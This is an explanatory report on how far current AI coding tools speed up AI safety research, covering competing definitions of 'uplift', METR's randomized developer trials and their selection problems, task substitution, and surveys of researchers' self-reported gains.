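# How Much Current AI Assistance Speeds Up AI Safety Research: The Evidence

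## What does it mean to say that AI speeds up research?

AI safety research is technical work that aims to make AI systems safe. Researchers increasingly use AI tools for this work, especially coding agents, which write, run and correct code over many steps from a person's instructions. Many plans for managing advanced AI assume that these tools already speed up safety research and that AI systems will later do much of it. Estimates of the speedup vary widely. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks with AI tools in early 2025. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that the tools saved one METR staff member time by a factor of about 13 in January 2026. Better tools explain some of the difference. Some of the rest arises because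 "speedup" can refer to several quantities, which can differ by a factor of two or more for the same person on the same day.

### What safety researchers do, and what they hand over

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the aim as gathering evidence about whether a system is trustworthy. Evaluation researchers build tests of whether a model has a given capability or tendency. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists tests of a model's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, ability to complete long tasks alone, and awareness of its own situation. Alignment training changes how a model learns so that it does what its developers intend, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Theorists work mainly with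 mathematics and argument, on subjects such as decision theory or corrigibility, which is an AI system's readiness to accept correction.

Researchers in these branches do much of the same work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research, including safety work, into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Coding agents have advanced furthest in experiment design, because much of it is writing and debugging code and preparing data. In analysis, AI systems already draw charts and pick out patterns across many runs. There is less evidence on the other two stages. Chan and colleagues found limited data on how well AI systems monitor large training runs. On ideas, they cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two proposals would score better on benchmarks, sometimes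 more accurately than human experts.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the broadest picture of what people delegate to AI. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Operating software made up 17% of sessions, planning or exploring 14%, and analysis or prose 13%. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The users came from every major occupation, so these shares are only a rough guide to what a safety team delegates.

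Researchers also spend much of their day on work that coding agents don't do. The categories Chan and colleagues drew up for tracking researchers' time include programming, meetings and reading papers, as well as tasks that exist only because of AI, such as directing a coding assistant and reviewing its output. An evaluation engineer who programs for most of the day and a theorist who mostly reads and thinks could therefore get very different gains from the same tool.

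### Three measures of the same day

Researchers in this area call the gain a person gets from AI "uplift", but they use the word inconsistently. Gipiškis and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, point out that the UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for the help AI might give to bad actors, while OpenAI has used it for differences between successive model versions. The word has several meanings even within ordinary productive work, and METR separated three of them in a May 2026 note on task substitution and uplift.

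Uplift on old tasks starts from the work that a person would do on a typical day before AI was available. It is the time which that work takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work that the person chooses once AI is available, including any work that makes no use of AI. Value uplift compares what the two days are worth: the value of a day's work with AI divided by the value of a day's work without it, when the person is free to change the mix of tasks. Under some simplifying assumptions METR expects a fixed order:

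uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, and the engineer finishes four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

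Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours a day on documents and 4 on pull requests, finishing one of either per hour. AI then doubles the speed of pull requests, and the researcher keeps the same schedule, so a day now produces 4 documents and 8 pull requests instead of 4 of each. With AI, the old day's work would take 4 + 2 = 6 hours instead of 8, so uplift on old tasks is a ratio of 8/6, or a 33% gain. Without AI, the new day's work would take 4 + 8 = 12 hours instead of 8, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or a 50% gain. Value uplift depends on what the work is worth. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, a gain of about 41%.

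The order of the three figures follows from the engineer's freedom to choose what to work on. With AI, the old day's work takes six hours, so the engineer could spend the other two on more of the same mix and finish a third more of everything, for a third more value. Any mix the engineer prefers to that one must be worth at least as much, so value uplift is at least 33%. Without AI, the new day's work would have taken twelve hours, so the engineer could have done two-thirds of it in the old eight-hour day, for two-thirds of its value. The engineer chose a different mix at the time, which, if the choice was sensible, was worth at least as much. The new day is therefore worth at most one and a half times the old one, an uplift of at most 50%.

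*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the exact conditions. The person has the same number of hours before and after AI, AI lengthens no task, and the person picks the most valuable mix of tasks both times. The value function must also be "homogeneous of degree one", meaning that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much. Economists have long known the result in another form. If hours are treated as money and tasks as goods, it is A. A. Konüs's theorem that the true change in the cost of living lies between an index based on the old shopping basket and one based on the new basket.

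Some of these conditions hold less well in research. A second batch of similar experiments seldom teaches as much as the first, so doubling everything may not double the value. METR also names several ways the order could reverse. People divide their time according to the gains they expect, so a researcher who overrates AI may move hours into work where it helps little, and uplift could then be lower with the new mix of work than with the old one. People may also use AI on a task where it is still slow because they want to learn the tool. And the division of a day into "tasks" is partly arbitrary.

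### A researcher who codes for half the day

METR's transcript analysis uses an example closer to a research job, in which a person spends four hours coding with Claude Code and four hours in meetings. Suppose that AI makes the coding four times as fast and the meetings no faster, and that coding also filled half the day before AI.

The old day's coding now takes one hour instead of four, so the whole old day takes five hours instead of eight. Uplift on old tasks is therefore 8/5 = 1.6x, or 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4). The new day contains four hours of coding that would have taken sixteen hours by hand, plus four hours of meetings, so uplift on new tasks is (4 × 4 + 4)/8 = 2.5x. If both kinds of work have equal weight in value, as they did in the engineer's square root, then four times the code with everything else unchanged produces 4^0.5 = 2x the value.

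This researcher could truthfully report 1.6x, 2x or 2.5x. METR's analysis, written three months before the note that separated the measures, gives 2.5x as the person's total uplift. Under the note's definitions, 2.5x is the uplift on new tasks, and the gain in value is probably smaller.

The gaps between the three figures grow as tools improve. The table still assumes that half the day goes to the accelerated work, both before and after the speedup, and that both kinds of work have equal weight. The 2x and 5x rows match METR's two published examples, and the 20x row applies the same arithmetic to a larger speedup.

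| Speedup on the accelerated half | Uplift on old tasks | Value uplift | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.5x |
| 4x | 1.6x | 2x | 2.5x |
| 5x | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |
| 20x | 1.90x | 4.47x | 10.5x |

Uplift on new tasks has no upper limit, but uplift on old tasks can't exceed 2x here, however good the tool is, because it doesn't shorten four of the original eight hours.

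The value column depends on a guess about how the two kinds of work combine. Cunningham's *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026) gives the range of possible output gains when a share s of a person's time is sped up by a factor of β. If the two kinds of work are useful only in fixed proportion, output rises by 1/((1 − s) + s/β), which is 1.6x for our researcher and equals the uplift on old tasks. If each can fully replace the other, the researcher does best to code all day and gains the full 4x. An intermediate case gives β^s, or 2x. In that case people keep dividing their hours as before, so a coding share that stayed at half is some evidence for 2x.

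The gain in output also depends on whether the time share is measured before or after people start using AI. In Cunningham's tables, if people readily shift towards the work AI speeds up, a 5x speedup on tasks that took a tenth of the working day before AI raises output by 40%. If the tasks take a tenth of the day after AI, the gain under the same assumption is 8.7%.

### Work that people do only because it became cheap

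The gap between value uplift and uplift on new tasks comes from task substitution. People move their time towards work that AI has made faster, and some of that work is worth little. Cunningham illustrates this with his own case. If he spends five minutes a day having ChatGPT do a literature review that would have taken him eight hours, then on paper he does sixteen hours of work in an eight-hour day. But he would not have spent eight hours a day on literature reviews without ChatGPT, so his real gain is far less than a doubling.

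METR (2026), in its report on a survey of technical workers, gives a similar example. An academic spends four hours of a forty-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. The week's speedup is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x, but the only added output is the website. Kwa (2026) collected similar examples from METR's staff: a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, a web page for watching long agent runs, and a complete rework of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

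METR calls such tasks "Cadillac tasks". Cunningham compares them to a Cadillac that suddenly costs as much as a Toyota. Many people would then buy one, but it would be wrong to say that each of them had gained the Cadillac's old price in value. He and Whitfill show that when people take on tasks they never did before, the uplift on those tasks can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor. One of them had built almost no personal software until a model could produce a working app in one attempt. They note that his not having built such apps before is evidence that the apps were worth little compared with the months they would have taken.

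Such work has some value, and Kwa uses people's choices to infer a minimum. Suppose AI makes a marginal chore 25 times as fast, and a sensible researcher chooses to spend an hour on it instead of on core work. That hour must be worth at least as much as an hour of core work by hand. The same chore would have taken 25 hours by hand, so each of those hours is worth at least 1/25 as much as an hour of core work.

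One METR staff member would not have done 3.5 of 8 pull requests without AI, and those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken by hand. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of Claude-assisted work would not have been done without AI. Eight pull requests is a very small sample, but both shares are large enough to matter.

Substitution can also happen within a category of work while that category's share of the day stays the same. Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. They combined an 80% time saving on the tasks people brought to Claude with the share of all work, about 11%, that falls in the same categories as those tasks. METR objects that people probably bring Claude the particular memos and translations on which it saves the most time, so the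 same saving may not hold for others in the category. Similarly, the researcher above may spend half the day on coding both before and after but produce quite different code, including some that nobody would have written by hand. In that case, 2x is too high.

The shift can also be towards more valuable work. METR notes that speed figures can miss cases in which AI makes such work possible. A team that measured only how much faster it does its old tasks would overlook that gain.

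### Converting between units

Trials usually report a change in task time, whereas surveys and laboratories tend to report a multiple. The speedup factor is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. METR's trial of early 2025 found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, which is 1/1.19 = 0.84x. For the developers who returned for a later trial, METR found that tasks took 18% less time, which is 1/0.82 = 1.22x. Each end of an interval has to be converted separately, and the result is lopsided. The range from 38% less time to 9% more becomes 1.61x to 0.92x.

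The phrase "20% faster" can mean 20% less time, which is a 1.25x speedup, or 20% more output per hour, which is 1.2x. The difference is trivial at that size but very large at larger percentages, since 80% less time is 5x and 90% less is 10x.

The speedup on AI-assisted tasks can also be larger than the speedup on the whole job. The researcher's 4x speedup on coding amounted to between 1.6x and 2.5x over the full day.

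Kwa expresses one person's value uplift as researcher uplift, which can be serial or parallel. A serial uplift of 2x means AI is as useful as making every researcher work twice as fast at everything, while a parallel uplift of 2x means it is as useful as doubling the number of researchers. Neither measures how much faster a field advances, which also depends on computing power.

### Four kinds of evidence

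Randomized trials randomly assign whether a person may use AI on a given task, then compare how long the tasks take. This removes many distortions, but only for the people and tasks that enter the trial. In METR's trial of late 2025, some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. The trial therefore missed some of the people and tasks with the largest expected gains, so its result probably understates the true effect. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. It is also unclear which kind of uplift such a trial measures, because METR suspects that participants chose a mix of tasks somewhere between the one they had before AI and the one they have with it.

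Surveys are cheap and can reach thousands of people, but their estimates are typically biased upward. Respondents have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, and in the early-2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. Respondents may also interpret a question about speed differently, with one thinking of old tasks and another of new ones. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's internal surveys have the new ones in mind, which would inflate their answers. METR's own 2026 survey asked about speed and value separately, and the median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in value, depending on the question. The people who reply may also be unusual, since only about 2% of those METR emailed did so.

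Usage records make it possible to estimate speedup without asking people for their own estimates. For its transcript analysis, METR had a language model read logs of coding-agent sessions and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in them. METR divides that estimate by the time the person spent at the keyboard and calls the result the time savings factor. It treats this factor as a soft upper bound on a person's uplift for two reasons. The logs contain only tasks that people chose to give to an agent, including low-value extras, and the model's estimates are for a generic engineer, although specialists would do their own kind of work faster. Unlike trials that assign tasks one at a time, usage records can capture the gain from running several agents at once.

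Output counts, such as lines of code or merged pull requests, are the easiest evidence to collect but the least direct measure of value. AI may write longer code for the same function, and it makes barely useful code easy to produce. Epoch AI, a research institute that had language models estimate the unassisted hours behind merged pull requests at OpenAI, calls such estimates an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built differently. Kwa nevertheless prefers output counts to estimates of coding speed, because how much code people produce depends partly on how much time they choose to spend on it, which partly reflects what the code is worth to them. His simplest model raises the multiple by which code output grew to the power of coding's share of the day, which gave 4^0.5 = 2x above. He says that wordy code, barely useful code and people coding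 because they enjoy it, among other things, would make the result too high.

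## What have randomized trials with developers found?

METR has run two randomized trials in which programmers did their own work, some of it with AI and some without. In the first, from early 2025, experienced developers took longer when they could use AI. In the second, which began in August 2025, the estimates suggested that AI sped developers up, but so many developers avoided working without AI that METR now considers the method unreliable. METR recruited both groups as open-source developers, not as safety researchers, so the results apply to safety research only as far as the two kinds of work are similar.

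### How METR ran the early-2025 trial

Most earlier experiments had found that AI helps programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compares its trial with six previous studies, all of which showed gains. In one of them, developers were 56% faster with AI, but they were writing a very basic web server, and the training data of AI models probably contained many similar programs. Other studies counted developers' output in their ordinary jobs. In three experiments with 4,867 developers, those who had an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, according to Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026). However, developers can also raise such a count by splitting the same job into smaller tasks.

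METR wanted real tasks and a measure that AI could not inflate. It recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and broke longer ones into pieces of up to two hours where possible. The developer forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without.

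On issues randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and mainly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. On the other issues, they could not use generative AI but could still use search engines. METR paid developers $150 an hour, trained each of them to use Cursor on a live call and asked them to record their screens. The developers reported how long they spent on each issue, including any changes they made after a colleague's review.

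Because issues differ greatly in size, Becker and colleagues did not simply compare the two averages. They fitted this equation:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time an issue took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for difficulty, and ε is the variation the other terms leave unexplained. Because the model uses logarithms, the proportional change in task time with AI is e^β − 1. The estimate of β was about 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by more, 34%, because the issues in the AI group happened to be slightly harder by the developers' forecasts.

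Three-quarters of the 16 developers were slower with AI. But the confidence interval for the slowdown starts at 2%, barely above zero, and resampling developers as well as issues made it somewhat wider. The trial is much stronger evidence against a large speedup for these developers than it is for a slowdown.

### What the developers believed

Before they started, the developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. At that rate, a task that takes an hour without AI would take 48 minutes with it, but METR's estimate implies about 71 minutes. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% cut and 54 machine-learning specialists a 38% cut, although METR had described the set-up in detail and offered money for accurate answers.

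The developers badly misjudged how much AI would help overall, but they ranked the issues roughly correctly. Their forecasts of how long each issue would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times, at 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it. They could also tell where AI would help more. The slowdown shrank steadily as the time saving they forecast grew, and AI did not slow them down on issues where they forecast a saving of at least a third.

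Screen recordings offer a partial explanation. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of video in segments of about ten seconds. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing it and sitting idle. Some said the work took less effort with AI, while others noticed no difference. Work that feels easier may also feel shorter. After the trial ended, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor.

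Subtracting 40 points from every other self-reported gain would be a mistake. According to METR, this is the only study that has compared a survey with a field experiment for the same people and the same measure. Surveys tend to show larger gains than experiments, but most of the relevant surveys are newer than most of the experiments, and the tools improved greatly in the meantime.

### Why AI may have slowed them down

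Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. Each check splits 246 issues into smaller groups, and they warn that the sample is too small for firm conclusions about any single factor.

Over-optimism about AI is one of the five factors that likely contributed to the slowdown. Developers were free not to use AI, so those who knew it was slowing them down would presumably have stopped. Another factor is familiarity, as the slowdown was larger on issues of a type the developer knew well and on issues that needed little outside reference material. The size of the projects probably mattered too, as developers reported that AI sometimes edited unrelated parts of large files. A fourth factor is the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions from Cursor's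 AI, and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed issues checking and cleaning up its output. Finally, much of what a developer knows about an old project has never been written down. One developer explained that the team knew which odd case of backwards compatibility a particular line protected, and that this was very hard to convey to a model.

Participants' accounts fit this pattern. One spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then reverted all the changes and wrote the solution without it. Another, who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a version of the code), estimated that a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI.

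Several of the unresolved factors concern the trial itself. Some developers said that taking part led them to use AI more than was sensible. Developers chose the order of their issues and may have done the ones without AI when they had more energy. They may also have done more on each issue when AI made extras easy to add. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. The developers who said that their issues had grown because of such extras were slowed down less than the rest.

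There is only thin evidence that the developers' inexperience with Cursor explains the result. Only 44% had used it before, but results were similar for those with and without earlier experience, and did not improve noticeably over the first 50 hours of use. Beyond 50 hours there was a speedup of roughly 25%, but it came from one developer. A second developer later told METR that they had also had more than 100 hours of experience before the trial, and including their issues reduces that group's speedup to about zero. Waiting for the AI took up only about 4% of the time. Developers used AI sparingly compared with what was possible, and METR did not test whether heavier use, such as running many attempts in parallel and keeping the best, would have helped.

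Becker and colleagues largely ruled out the more mundane explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used comparable editors in both conditions were 24% slower with AI, and those who completed every issue assigned to them were 21% slower. The slowdown was also similar when METR measured time from the recordings instead of from developers' reports. Developers used AI in only three of the 54 labelled recordings of issues where it was not allowed.

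### The follow-up trial

After the first trial, one participant told METR they would be unlikely to join another because they did not want to give up AI for half of their work. This feeling turned out to be common. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, in which 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The 47 new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. As before, developers submitted their own tasks, which METR then randomized, but METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

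| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI helped. But a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference between the first trial and the returning developers at a little over two standard errors, which chance alone would seldom produce. Better tools are the most likely cause, because coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex spread among open-source developers during 2025. However, six of the original 16 developers did not take part again, and some of the difference could come from who was willing to return.

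METR worries most about the two problems described earlier. Some developers refuse to work without AI, and others hold back the tasks on which they expect it to help most. Refusal has become more common, even though METR paid people to work on tasks they chose themselves. It lowers the estimate if the developers who refuse do gain more from AI than others, as they expect.

One developer said he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. To see how much this can matter, suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. With all ten in the trial, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. METR's equation averages proportional changes, not hours, so it would show a cut of about 21%. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the trial shows no effect.

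Lower pay probably made both problems worse by giving developers less reason to accept working without AI. METR (2026) thinks that rising expectations of AI contributed more than the pay cut. Either way, these problems lower the estimate.

The direction of the bias is less clear for developers who run several agents at once, because they often work on something unrelated while an agent is busy. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slower than it is, while counting only the minutes spent writing prompts, and leaving out the time lost switching between tasks, makes it look faster.

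METR noticed smaller problems as well. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the long ones, the finished tasks make working without AI look faster than it is. Others said that their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation it included, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Some chose different kinds of tasks now that they had agents, so the time saved within the trial may not correspond to the value gained.

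METR's conclusion that the estimate is probably a lower bound depends on the missing developers and tasks being the ones with the most to gain from AI. The first trial supports this somewhat, because developers there could tell which of their tasks AI would help with more. But it also gives reason to doubt their predictions of how large the gain would be. METR adds that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that this minority probably includes the heaviest users of AI, who may be of most interest.

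METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the new data as suggesting that recent models cause "material acceleration". This is a stronger claim than in METR's original post, which calls the data very weak evidence about how much the speedup has grown. The swing in the estimates, the likely direction of the bias and what participants told METR make a reasonable case for a real gain in late 2025, but they do not show how large it was.

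### Differences between tasks and developers

If the missing tasks and people had more to gain from AI, we would expect signs of it among those that remained. TFD (2026), who writes under initials, looked for them in METR's released data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD estimated that AI cut task time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. In a second model, which let the effect vary by developer, the largest estimated cut for any developer was 25%.

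TFD then made a rough guess at what the trial had missed. It assumed that the trial left out half of the tasks and half of the developers, and that these resemble the most favourable cases in the sample. Including the missing tasks raises the typical developer's time saving from 6% or 7% to about 10%, and the best developer's from 25% to about 28%. The average of the two is about 20%, or a speedup factor of 1.25x.

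TFD does not offer this as a best guess, and it could be too high or too low. TFD picked the one-hour threshold after some experimenting, because it made the difference between tasks larger, and the analysis gives no measure of uncertainty. Tasks on which AI could save an hour are also long, so the 12% may partly reflect length. On the other hand, the tasks missing from the sample may be nothing like those in it. The developer who avoided 20-hour tasks described a saving of 90%, which no adjustment based on the remaining tasks can account for.

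### Trials that don't need people to give up AI

METR listed six options for further research. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay, so that more people comply. It could assign AI by developer instead of by task, so that each person works either with AI or without it throughout. Developers would then have less incentive to withhold particular tasks, but refusals would be more common, and METR would be comparing only 57 developers instead of 800 tasks. Three other options don't use randomization. METR could study records of AI use, write better questionnaires or test what agents can do alone. The sixth option is to give everyone the same fixed task.

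When the task is fixed, developers can't hold back the work on which AI helps most. But fixed tasks are less realistic, which is why METR let developers choose their own in the first place. Developers may also still refuse to take part if half of them must work by hand, and METR expects trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. Keeping AI out of the control group has become laborious too. In the uplift study in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), people tried to reproduce the results of published papers, some of them in machine learning, either by hand or with Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Those working by hand had to add a code to every Google query to suppress the AI-written summaries.

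METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes a November 2026 pilot in which every participant had AI and was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which further trains an existing model on new data. The Fable 5 group took roughly 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

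This study comes much closer to research engineering than fixing bugs in an old code library does, and nobody has to give up AI. Measuring active human time also avoids the question of how to count hours when an agent works alone. But the study compares two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much either speeds up work compared with working by hand. It also uses only one task, with a single, easily measured score that coding agents can repeatedly test their progress against. METR published it as a research note, which goes through less review than its research posts.

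As more trials with different designs are run, they will get harder to compare. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines meant to prevent this, drawn from the trial traditions of medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. The guidelines could be used to plan new studies and judge existing ones.

### How far the results carry over to safety research

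No published randomized trial appears to have compared AI safety researchers working on their own projects with and without AI. METR's pilot and the reproduction study are closest in subject, but neither used tasks from a safety team's own agenda. Anthropic has also run a randomized trial with software developers, but it tested whether AI assistance weakens the skills people build at work.

The early-2025 result probably applies poorly to safety research, where people often write small pieces of new code for a single experiment and then throw them away. Several factors that Becker and colleagues linked to the slowdown are weaker in such work, because the code is far shorter than a million lines, contains few undocumented decisions from years ago, and may use a library the researcher doesn't know well. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with a substantial speedup on small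 new projects or in unfamiliar code. In the experiments that Exame describes, less experienced developers gained more, which suggests that researchers who are new to a method may also gain more. Researchers who maintain a large shared codebase for training or evaluating models are more like METR's original participants.

The follow-up trial is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument. Its new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including some smaller, younger ones, and their estimated gain was only 4%. This figure doesn't support the argument, but it doesn't refute it either, because the projects were mixed and the recruits may have withheld more of their best tasks.

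Research also differs from open-source work in how people find errors. The developers in METR's first trial knew that another experienced contributor would usually check their code, and they counted the time they spent on corrections. Experiments often get no such check. If an agent introduces a subtle error, the script may still run and produce a plausible chart, and a trial that timed the work until completion would record a quick success. Any trial of safety researchers would need some way to judge whether the results were right.

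Coding tools do not shorten every part of research. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, one safety researcher says his team's experiments became much slower to repeat when it moved from toy models to real ones, because training took longer and the evaluations were less clear. He thought six to twelve months of progress in tools might give a speedup of 1.5x to 2x over the year before. Another participant in the discussion agreed that researchers waste a lot of time on menial work but doubted that it would be easy to automate.

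Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a researcher spent half the day coding before AI. If coding now takes 18% less time, as it did for METR's returning developers, the same day's work takes 9% less time, a speedup of about 1.10x. If coding takes 38% less time, the most favourable end of METR's interval, the speedup is about 1.23x. These figures are based on the tools of late 2025 and on tasks that developers were willing to do by hand, so they are probably too low for a researcher using agents in late 2026.

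## How much faster do researchers and engineers say they work?

Surveys can include the people who dropped out of METR's second trial, because respondents don't have to give up AI. METR has since run one of the more detailed surveys, and Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times since 2025. The average gains reported for 2026 range from 1.4x to about 4x, and much of that range comes from differences in the questions, the respondents and the type of average.

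### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 48 founders and managers, and a few others. It recruited them through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its own staff's contacts, and paid about 70% of them, $200 on average. On average, respondents had been programming for 12 years, using AI for it for 19 months, and using coding agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code. METR's staff and their contacts replied at a far higher rate than strangers, so the sample over-represents people who already follow this subject.

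METR asked one question about speed, which was how long people's tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked three questions about value, which it defined as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". First, it asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Second, it asked how many equally skilled copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Third, it asked what fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI. Someone who answers "two months", "two copies" and "half" reports a value uplift of 2x on all three questions.

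The median for speed, 3x, is higher than the medians for value, 1.4x to 2x, as expected if the speed question captures uplift on new tasks. For the researcher who codes for half the day, a 3x uplift on new tasks corresponds to a value uplift of about 2.2x, slightly more than METR's respondents reported. METR had expected task substitution to make the gap between speed and value wider.

METR also asked one of the value questions about three dates. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

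### What people said at the time

METR considers the recalled 1.3x consistent with what the developers in its early-2025 trial believed. Those developers were wrong, but the survey respondents may still be right about the same period, since presumably few of them spent it fixing bugs in million-line projects they had known for years.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2025) surveyed 1,963 technically skilled workers between January and March 2025. Half used large language models for two hours a week or less, mostly for general purposes such as search, explanation and writing, and respondents expected only a modest loss of productivity if they had to stop. To get 1.3x as much done in a 40-hour week with two hours of AI use, someone would have to get as much done in each of those two hours as in seven ordinary ones. METR's respondents probably used AI more than that, so the speedup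 they recalled may be right for them, but it is too high for technical workers in general.

Researchers at the leading AI companies gave lower figures still, though to a different question. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, polled a handful of them from late 2024 and summarised the first four answers as about 1.1x to 1.2x. The five answers by March 2025 were 1.05x to 1.1x, 1.15x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 2x, and the lowest came from someone who no longer worked at the frontier. The poll asked how much AI multiplied progress on algorithms, compared with a world that had no AI systems from after 2022. The question was about a company's progress, so a researcher who personally worked much faster could still answer 1.2x. The pollsters suspected that at least two respondents had missed this distinction.

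### How well the answers hold together

METR started with 359 responses and gave each one points for anomalies. A response received three points if its value and speed answers pointed in opposite directions, one if its "months" and "copies" answers differed by a factor of three or more, and one if its shares of working time added up to 150% or more. METR removed the ten responses with more than five points. Only about a third of respondents had no points at all, and impossible divisions of working time were by far the most common anomaly. Most of METR's main results don't depend on the cutoff, though the 3x median for speed can shift.

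Answers to the three value questions correlated moderately. METR had worded the "fraction" question so that the answers would roughly mirror those to the "months" question, but it found a clear discrepancy. It had also expected the "copies" answers to be the highest, because several people sharing one person's job lose time to coordination, but it could not clearly confirm this. The medians for these three nearly identical questions differ by a factor of 1.4, which is as large as the whole gain implied by the lowest median. Even close agreement would have been weak evidence of accuracy, because people can be consistently wrong and, as METR notes, respondents may have guessed that it would compare their answers.

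If AI doubled the value of someone's work, they should be willing to give up a lot to keep it. The median respondent claimed they would forgo 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month, but METR considers this weak support for such a gain. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate each person's salary from their employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated wage. Most of the benefit of an employee's extra output also goes to the employer, so the salary an employee would forgo is a poor measure of what that output is worth.

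METR then looked closely at the seven people who had given at least two value answers of 10x or more. It could inspect public work by two of them, and it is confident that both overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not match its sense of what agents can do. One respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this had raised the speed or quantity of output more than its value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

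These seven people barely affect the medians, which would stay the same if they had all answered 3x instead of 10x. The check matters more for surveys that report a mean, which a few very high answers can raise considerably.

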